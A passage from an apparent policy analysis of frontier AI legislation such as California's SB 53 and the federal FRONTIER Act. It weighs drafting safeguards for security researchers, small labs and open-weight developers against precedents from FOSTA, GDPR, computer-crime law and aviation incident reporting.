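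Researchers and companies have since tried to make testing less risky. In 2025 several members of the 2024 group proposed a standard way to report flaws in AI models, modelled on software bug reporting. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a later paper, describes efforts to catalogue AI flaws as still fragmented. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, launched a legal framework for good-faith AI research in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that it was meant to build on the Justice Department's policy. The framework protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also relaxed their models' filters for security professionals they have verified.

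The fears in these accounts come mainly from contracts the companies wrote themselves. SB 53 might make companies stricter about outside testing or more open to it, but no study has measured its effect on researchers.

### FOSTA and the websites that closed

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) is the clearest American example of indirect restriction. Congress passed it in 2018 after families of trafficked girls campaigned against Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for commercial sex. The Senate vote was 97 to 2. FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also removed some of the immunity that websites normally have for what their users post.

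*Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new crime in about three years. Prosecutors told the auditors that the law was new and that older laws had worked well against the same offenders. They may have used it more since then.

That count understates FOSTA's effect. Craigslist removed its personal ads before the president signed the bill. The Lily's *One year ago, a bill targeting online sex trafficking took effect* reports that the company wanted to avoid possible legal action and that dozens of smaller sites followed. The personals were free, so Craigslist gave up little by closing them, whereas a single prosecution could have been ruinous.

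Many sex workers had used these sites to find clients and check whether they were safe. *Erased*, by Blunt and Wolf, reports on a survey that sex workers designed and ran, with 98 people who worked online and 38 who worked mainly on the street. The vast majority said their finances had worsened, and many found it harder to screen clients. Fight for the Future (2025), a group that campaigns against internet censorship, cites a 2022 survey by a sex workers' organisation in Rhode Island. Of those surveyed, 39 per cent reported more physical and sexual assault after FOSTA, and 11 per cent said the law had forced them to work on the street.

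These surveys have no comparison group and rely on people's memories, and the organisations that ran them opposed the law. A harder problem is that federal authorities used older statutes to seize Backpage in April 2018, the same month FOSTA became law. According to GAO, the two events together disrupted the whole market. The seizure alone would probably have caused some of the lost income and safety that Blunt and Wolf found. Craigslist's decision is better evidence about FOSTA, because it came before the seizure and the company acted out of fear of the new law.

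It is also debatable whether sex workers were unintended targets. The new crime covers prostitution as well as trafficking, so legislators almost certainly expected advertising to become harder. They are less likely to have wanted to remove the tools that sex workers used to avoid violent clients.

Frontier AI laws should have a weaker effect of this kind, since they do not threaten developers with prison for what their users do. The vetoed SB 1047 was closer to FOSTA because it included liability for harm. But laws without criminal penalties can still create the incentive that led Craigslist to act. An independent researcher brings an AI company very little revenue, so the company loses almost nothing by refusing service when its lawyers see any risk.

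### Small firms and the EU's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Economists have studied its effects on small firms more closely than those of almost any other technology law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines mobile apps. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture investment. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

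| Study | Data | Main estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janßen and colleagues | 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, 2016–2019 | About a third of apps left; the number of new apps fell by half | No group of apps outside the law's reach for comparison |
| Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018 version) | Venture deals in the EU and the United States, 2017–2018 | About 18 per cent fewer EU deals a week, and the average deal about 40 per cent smaller, relative to the US | Covers only the first few months |
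| Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg | Suppliers to more than 27,000 websites | Websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors after a week; market concentration rose 17 per cent | The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018 |

The app study's result is the most dramatic and has drawn the most serious criticism. Responding to an early version, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that it lacked a control condition and a key variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps the law had driven out. Google also removes apps for its own reasons, and a list of missing apps does not show who removed each one or why. The fall in new apps may matter more than the exits, because many abandoned apps have few users. Nobody can predict which new apps will become popular, so halving their number is likely to deprive users of some future successes. Janßen and colleagues used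 a model of the app market to estimate that GDPR reduced consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

Jia, Jin and Wagman used American deals as a comparison group for European ones. But an investor who moved money from Berlin to Boston because of GDPR would have lowered the European figure and raised the American one, which exaggerates the loss. A deal that an investor merely postponed for a few months would also look lost. However, many American startups had European customers and so had to comply with GDPR too, which would make the loss look smaller.

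All three studies measure costs much better than benefits. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the app study, says the law made European apps less intrusive, but the estimate of consumer surplus does not count that benefit. A website that shares its visitors' data with fewer advertising companies is doing what the law intended. The data cannot show whether an app closed because compliance was too expensive or because its business depended on selling data without consent.

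The GDPR results on apps and investment are a poor guide to SB 53, because GDPR applies to firms of almost any size while SB 53 leaves out nearly every small firm. The results are more relevant to the EU's AI Act, which reaches much smaller developers.

In the study of website suppliers, websites were more likely to drop their smaller suppliers, which left Google and Facebook with a larger share of the remaining business. The finding may apply more widely, because a small firm can lose business this way even if the law puts no duties on it. A large AI developer might decide that hiring a well-known auditing company is easier to defend to a regulator than hiring a two-person firm of safety testers.

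### Open-weight releases since the laws took effect

Companies have not stopped publishing the weights of their largest models, as they might have if frontier AI laws discouraged open-source developers. In late October 2026, when SB 53 and the EU's rules were both in force, the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company first spent three weeks on extra training. Amazon released Ergo, another open-weight model, on 1 December.

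These releases disprove the strongest prediction, that the rules would end large open models from European or American companies. They are much weaker evidence that the laws had no effect, partly because the American laws may not cover the models. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its parameters at a time. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, Mistral would have needed about 320 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That is about 20 times as much text as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, so Large 4 is probably well below the threshold. It would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk at about 32 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a model released in 2026.

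Publishing weights can also be worth the cost of complying. One reason is competition with China, as the title of an earlier article, Stanciuc's *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (2026), suggests. Mistral also markets the model to customers who want to run AI on their own servers without depending on a foreign provider. If demand for such models rose sharply in 2026, releases could have increased even if the laws had discouraged some developers.

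A law might also affect the terms or timing of a release. Mistral Large 4's licence allows commercial use, but companies that want to sell access to the model need a separate contract, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開* (2026). Its predecessor was released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition. The most likely explanation is commercial, since Mistral sells access itself and would rather not compete with cloud companies offering its own model. An outsider who saw only the stricter licence could easily have blamed the AI Act.

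Even if someone published a good count of releases before and after the laws, it would have the same weakness. Comparing developers that the laws cover with similar ones that they do not would be more informative. Chinese developers, which publish many of the best open models, are less exposed to American enforcement, but they also differ in their funding and their government's policies. A cluster of models trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP would suggest that developers were staying below the threshold on purpose, but outsiders might not notice it because few companies publish their training compute.

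Mistral and Amazon can also afford lawyers. A volunteer group that decided not to train or publish a model because it could not understand the rules would not appear in any list of releases.

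## Which drafting choices guard against misuse

Clear drafting matters even when enforcement is fair, because a volunteer group that cannot understand a law may give up before any official decides whether to act against the group. Most of the safeguards legislators could write into a frontier AI law have been tried in older statutes. Each has a drawback, usually that some dangerous conduct escapes the law.

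### Authorisation and intent

Legislators can protect bystanders by defining an offence so that officials must prove knowledge or intent. ElcomSoft was acquitted in 2002 because jurors had to find that the company knew it was breaking the law. Daniel Hale had no such defence, because the Espionage Act did not require prosecutors to prove that he meant harm. If the supply-chain statute the D.C. Circuit applied in Anthropic's case had required intent to harm the government, the Defense Department would have struggled to use it against a supplier that had stated its restrictions openly.

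Intent is a better test for crimes than for safety duties. A developer that carelessly loses control of a model can do as much damage as one that acts on purpose, so a duty to report incidents cannot depend on intent. SB 53 uses intent sparingly, for example to excuse a false statement about catastrophic risk that the developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

A rule based on authorisation depends on the system owner's permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act relied on authorisation without defining it, and courts disagreed about its meaning for decades. Such a rule also lets owners block security testing, even when they know their products are insecure.

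### Redrafting Michigan's definition

Michigan's pending bill would require large developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". An Illinois bill in committee since April 2025 uses the same phrase. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, disclose.io recommends two changes to this kind of wording.

The first drafting choice is to add Connecticut's requirement that the attacker lacked authorisation or exceeded it. This protects the two-person firm that a hospital hires to test its network, because the hospital gave permission. It also protects someone who uses a model to look for flaws in their own router.

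Michigan's broad words "assisted by" would be more useful if Connecticut's addition narrowed them. California's definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it omits a criminal who directs a model step by step to shut down a hospital. Michigan's wording includes that criminal, and with Connecticut's addition it would no longer include the hospital's own testers.

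However, if Michigan adopted Connecticut's whole definition, it would not cover a thief who copied millions of medical records and damaged nothing, because the definition requires an attack to impair the integrity or availability of data or a system. Michigan could avoid this by borrowing only the words about authorisation, or by adding data theft to the definition.

The second loophole concerns insiders, such as an engineer who uses a model to sabotage a power plant through their own login. Under the reasoning in *Van Buren*, someone who may enter a system does not exceed their authorisation merely by having a bad purpose, though a state court might read Connecticut's phrase "in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" more broadly. Legislators could add that authorisation depends on purpose, but Congress removed similar words from the federal computer-crime law in 1986 because they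 were too vague. Vagueness would do less harm in Michigan's bill, where the definition sets out what a developer should plan for and does not decide who goes to prison.

Disclose.io would also add a sentence stating that nothing in the act requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith security research on systems the user is allowed to test. Disclose.io admits that the bill already requires none of this. The sentence would still give a company's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the model answers questions about hacking. It would not require the company to answer such questions, or protect it if a third party sued.

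This leaves a loophole because a developer cannot tell who has permission. A criminal can claim to be a hired tester, and a company that wants to save money on safeguards can say it believed the claim. Michigan could limit the provision to developers that take reasonable steps to check. But an employer's name is the easiest thing to check, so this change would make access harder for researchers who work alone.

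| Conduct assisted by a model | Michigan's text | With Connecticut's full definition | With the research sentence as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired tester examines a hospital's network | Arguably a cyberattack | Not a cyberattack | Developer's lawyers can also cite the sentence |
| Researcher crashes a website while testing it uninvited | Cyberattack | Cyberattack | No change |
| Thief copies records and damages nothing | Cyberattack | Not a cyberattack | No change |
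| Engineer sabotages a plant through their own login | Cyberattack | Unclear | No change |
| Criminal who poses as a hired tester crashes a network | Cyberattack | Cyberattack | Developer has an excuse for helping |

New Jersey's pending bill avoids these problems by not naming cyberattacks. That gives developers less reason to block security work, but also less reason to plan for a serious attack.

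### Safe harbours for researchers

Even the redrafted Michigan bill would give researchers no rights. A safe harbour would give them rights because they could rely on it in court, which they cannot do with the Justice Department's charging policy.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed the best-known design in a position paper on AI companies' terms of service. They asked the companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for doing so.

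The legal promise is the easier one to keep because the company gives up little. It can still sue anyone who breaks the disclosure rules, and a court can decide afterwards whether the research was in good faith. The promise can also reduce the risk of prosecution, since a researcher the company has authorised is not accessing its systems "without authorization".

Account suspensions are harder, because an automated monitor has to act before anyone knows the user's motives. Longpre and his co-authors suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeals process. They did not want companies to choose their own testers, because a company might favour people who were unlikely to embarrass it. Independent approval addresses that problem, but researchers still need an institution to accept them. Anyone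 can appeal, though a researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision.

These promises were meant to be voluntary, but a state could require large developers to make them. It could also protect researchers from its own computer-crime law, but not from federal prosecution, so a complete safe harbour would need an act of Congress.

A safe harbour also needs a definition of good faith. The Justice Department's definition is a reasonable start, but it requires the researcher to act "solely" to test or fix a flaw. Someone who also hopes to win a contract or write a newspaper article might not qualify.

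### Immunity for prompt reports

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration responded by offering some immunity to people who reported their mistakes. Pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected the reports and removed the names.

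A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it excludes pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents but offers no immunity in return. Immunity for prompt, honest reports could help a small lab that discovers a problem late and fears that an attorney general will punish the admission. It would also make pretextual enforcement harder, because an official could not use such a report as a reason for a fine.

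The comparison with aviation has limits. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but few frontier developers, so removing a developer's name from a report might not hide its identity. Aviation's immunity also protects individuals, who have less to gain than a large company from breaking a rule and then confessing. A legislature could limit immunity to small labs or to accidental violations, and still require the developer to fix the problem.

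The latest federal proposal may discourage developers from looking for near misses. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses. The penalties could have this effect if they applied to the near miss itself. Penalties for hiding a near miss would instead encourage reporting.

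### Regulating companies instead of models

A law can protect small labs by exempting them, but compute thresholds do this only roughly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes regulating the company instead of the model. A law might cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount, whatever the size of its models. American banking and insurance laws already work similarly, because the products change faster than the firms.

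Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute thresholds mainly because training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047. Models of this type also improve when given more time to reason, which uses computing power after training.

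Training compute is also hard to count. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, a regulator has to decide whether to count the lost work. The regulator also has to decide whether to count the compute a developer uses to generate training data with another model. Two states with the same threshold could reach different answers. Companies might then arrange their training to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would have a reason to inspect how they train. An unfriendly official could also resolve each unsettled question against a small lab.

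A spending test would give clearer results for the three hypothetical developers above. The ten-person company that fine-tuned a downloaded model would certainly be exempt, even in Illinois. The lab with $3 billion and no revenue would be covered once it spent enough. The non-profit that trained a model with donated computing time would probably be exempt, at least under a definition like the July FRONTIER Act's, which counts only "amounts paid or incurred".

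Under a law that covers only companies whose AI spending exceeds a threshold, a small team with a much better training method could build a dangerous model and have no legal duties under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated research could weaken compute thresholds by making training cheaper. Cheaper training would weaken a spending threshold too, but that threshold would probably stay effective longer because the leading companies are likely to spend their savings on further research. Legislators would also have to define AI spending carefully, or the law might cover a retailer that spends heavily on predicting sales.

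California, New York and Illinois compromise by combining a compute test with a revenue test.

### Thresholds that officials can change

As computing gets cheaper, someone has to keep raising a fixed threshold, as officials did with the supercomputer export rules.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. bill that did not pass, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model at least every two years, but left the decision to Congress. Several state laws take the same approach. It prevents an official from lowering the threshold to catch a particular lab, but an outdated threshold can survive for years because the legislature is busy.

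The July FRONTIER Act would have let an Under Secretary raise the thresholds, but not lower them, after public comment. Changes would have taken effect at least 180 days after publication and applied only to later duties. But the bill also required the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that covered the developers who posed catastrophic risk and excluded those who did not. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, the Under Secretary could not have met that standard by raising the thresholds.

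Adjusting the compute threshold by an automatic formula would leave officials less discretion. For instance, the threshold could rise each year with the amount of compute that $100 million buys. That would keep small labs from crossing the threshold just because compute got cheaper, but it would also exempt more powerful models each year, whether or not they were any safer.

### A single enforcer

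California and New York let only their attorneys general seek penalties under their frontier AI laws, so a rival cannot use those laws the way Loewe, a hat manufacturer, used the Sherman Act against the unionized Danbury hatters.

The protection is incomplete in California because the state's Unfair Competition Law also lets people who have lost money sue over unlawful business practices. A rival might argue that a small lab had won customers by skipping its transparency report. The rival would struggle to prove a loss, but SB 53 could still be amended to say that a violation is not grounds for such a suit.

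When only the attorney general can enforce a statute, that person's likes and dislikes matter more, and nobody else can act if the office ignores a serious violation. Private suits are often the only remedy for whistleblowers, as in Trevor Murray's case against UBS. SB 53 sensibly lets employees sue over retaliation while leaving penalties to the state.

### The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model

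Deadlines, written reasons and court review matter most when an official can act before proving anything. A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July 2026 would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The bill required far more procedure than the export order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5.

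The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time for it. The order had to describe the danger and the conditions under which the order would be lifted.

| Time after the order | What would happen |
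|---|---|
| Within 3 days | The Secretary sends Congress the order and its preliminary basis |
| Within 10 days | The developer may request a hearing |
| Within 30 days of the request | The Secretary holds the hearing and decides |
| 45 days at most | The provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it |
| 90 days after a final order | The final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

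The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on essentially the same facts. A final order required a written finding, and the Secretary had to publish it, with redactions where necessary.

Another clause limited the older powers that officials used in 2026. It made this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order under another statute would have been unenforceable, and the developer could have sued at once. Anthropic could have challenged the June export order on this ground. But the clause applied only if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the official's grounds. An official could have relied on ordinary export control instead, and the Pentagon could still have excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The clause would also have prevented other federal agencies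 from using their own powers if a Secretary had wrongly ignored a real danger.

The procedure was weaker than it appears in the table. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day might have waited about a month for a decision, whereas the export-control episode lasted 18 days. The Secretary appointed the hearing officer and made the final determination. The Secretary had the burden of proof but only had to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill did not define "adequate evidence", which in federal procurement rules means only enough information to support a reasonable belief.

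The bill barred courts from blocking a provisional order until a final order replaced it. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court would ordinarily have reviewed it. The bill made an exception for claims that the emergency power itself was unconstitutional, but a developer that accused the Secretary of punishing its speech would be challenging only one use of the power, so its claim might not have qualified. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as blocking every constitutional claim and might have heard the case anyway, but a small lab could not have counted on that. Judge Lin blocked the government's actions against Anthropic within four weeks, and a developer might not have been able to get the same relief under this bill.

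Two gaps in the wording would also have helped an official with a bad motive. The bill defined imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Because catastrophic risk already meant a foreseeable and material risk of great harm, an official could argue that the risk was present long before the harm was close. The bill also did not require the Secretary to show that a milder measure would fail, although both supply-chain statutes require such a finding. Lin relied partly on that requirement when she ruled for Anthropic.

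Disobeying an order could have cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation carried up to ten years in prison. Few small labs would have risked those penalties to test whether an order was lawful.

Congress could easily improve the wording by requiring the Secretary to show that serious harm is likely within a stated period and that no narrower restriction would prevent it. It could also let a judge review a provisional order within a week, leaving it in force until then. The government could fairly object that judges may not understand the technical evidence that quickly, but judges already make urgent decisions about drugs and dangerous products.

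Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would leave stronger state laws in place, so more officials could act against the same developer. The July bill's clause on exclusive powers bound only federal officials, so a similar clause in the revision would not restrain a state.

California may soon have an emergency power too. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom's administration recommended one on 18 November, along with baseline standards for all AI developers. The next governor plans to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. The baseline standards could end SB 53's exemption for most small labs, depending on how legislators define a developer.

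The day after California's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors want a power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI objects that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would justify a shutdown. The objection is fair, though an outline cannot contain everything a bill will. But developers could train models to stay just below a purely numerical trigger, and the chosen test might miss new dangers.

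### Whistleblower rights that cover contractors

In *Lawson*, the Supreme Court had to rely on a contested reading of two words in a statute to protect contractors' staff, and SB 53 also leaves unclear whether such workers are covered. Legislators could settle this by protecting anyone who works for a developer, directly or through another firm. Without a ban on waiving whistleblower rights, like the one in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an AI company can offer a job or a severance payment in return for silence.

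Outside evaluation firms are not employees, so they would need a separate clause that bars developers from ending their contracts in retaliation. Under such a clause, a developer might have to keep an evaluator whose work was poor, or might hire fewer outside evaluators to avoid that risk. The statute could still let the developer end a contract for reasons it can prove, a test similar to the one for dismissals under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

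Broader coverage also means more weak claims and more people with access to trade secrets. A ban on waivers makes private settlements harder if it covers claims that have already arisen. A good law would therefore let workers settle past disputes but bar them from waiving the right to report danger.

In its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the July FRONTIER Act for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, although anyone could have used its incident-reporting system.

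### Expiry dates

In 1978, after the Watergate scandal, Congress passed a law creating independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials. The law would expire unless Congress renewed it. In the 1990s, one investigation that began with a land deal in Arkansas ended with a report on President Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. By then both parties had suffered from the law, and Congress let it lapse in 1999 without needing a majority to repeal it.

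Expiry dates are often a weaker safeguard against misuse, because legislators can keep renewing the law. Congress repeatedly renewed the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act before it let some of them lapse in 2020. A law can also lapse at a bad time, and companies may delay spending on compliance if they expect it to expire.

An expiry date helps guard against misuse when it applies to a power rather than a protection. Security researchers have to ask for their copyright exemption again every three years, so inaction hurts them. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that puts the expiry date on a power instead. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. Because the bill counts an open-source release as deployment, it would restrict open-weight developers much more than SB 53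 does, but the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Precedent | Where it appears | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation or intent in the definition | *Van Buren*; ElcomSoft's acquittal | Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack | Careless people and insiders may escape |
| Safe harbour for researchers | The weaker federal charging policy | None of the ten state measures | Attackers can pose as researchers |
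| Immunity for prompt reports | Aviation since 1976 | Not in SB 53 | Companies may report to avoid penalties |
| Duties tied to large companies | Banking and insurance law | Partly in California, New York and Illinois | Misses a small lab with a dangerous model |
| Adjustable thresholds | Supercomputer export rules | July FRONTIER Act, upwards only | May exclude efficient but dangerous models |
| Single public enforcer | *Loewe v. Lawlor*, where private suits did the harm | California and New York | Nobody else can seek penalties |
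| Findings, deadlines and court review | The two Anthropic rulings | July FRONTIER Act | Slower action against a real danger |
| Whistleblower rights for contractors, with no waivers | *Lawson* | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | More claims and more disclosure of secrets |
| Expiry date | Independent prosecutors | S. 2938 (bill) | The law may lapse when people need it |

### The case against exemptions

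Several of these safeguards exempt certain groups from a law, and others who want to avoid the law will try to qualify. A company could divide its work among subsidiaries to stay below a spending threshold, or pay a university in New York to train a model under the academic exemption. Legislators can address much of this with careful wording. The revenue tests already count affiliates, and the academic exemption could exclude models that a company plans to sell. Legislators could also require anyone claiming an exemption to prove that it applies. However, each added condition gives small labs more to prove, and the companies most able to hire lawyers will find it easiest to comply.

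Exemptions can also favour people with credentials, as New York's university exemption does, although a university affiliation is weak evidence that a particular test is safe. It is fairer to base exemptions on conduct, which could cover anyone who had permission, avoided unnecessary harm and reported the flaw, whoever employs them. But a developer has to decide whether to answer a request before it can see most of that conduct. As a modest remedy, Disclose.io proposes that developers publish what a researcher must do to qualify for access, so that someone without an institution can try to meet the standard.

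The most serious objection to exempting small developers is that they can still build dangerous models. An exemption for open-weight models would be especially hard to correct, since nobody can recall copies of the weights after release. Defenders of exemptions can reply that current laws mostly require developers to produce documents, and that a ten-person company's safety framework would probably prevent few disasters. General negligence and criminal laws still apply to exempt companies.

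This reply justifies sparing small developers from paperwork, but not ignoring one whose model can help someone make a biological weapon. A law could exempt small developers from routine duties and require them to notify the government only if their own tests revealed a specified dangerous ability. A developer could avoid that duty by not testing, so the law would also need to require a short, cheap test above some level of compute. If officials could change the test without public comment, they could design it to catch a developer they disliked.
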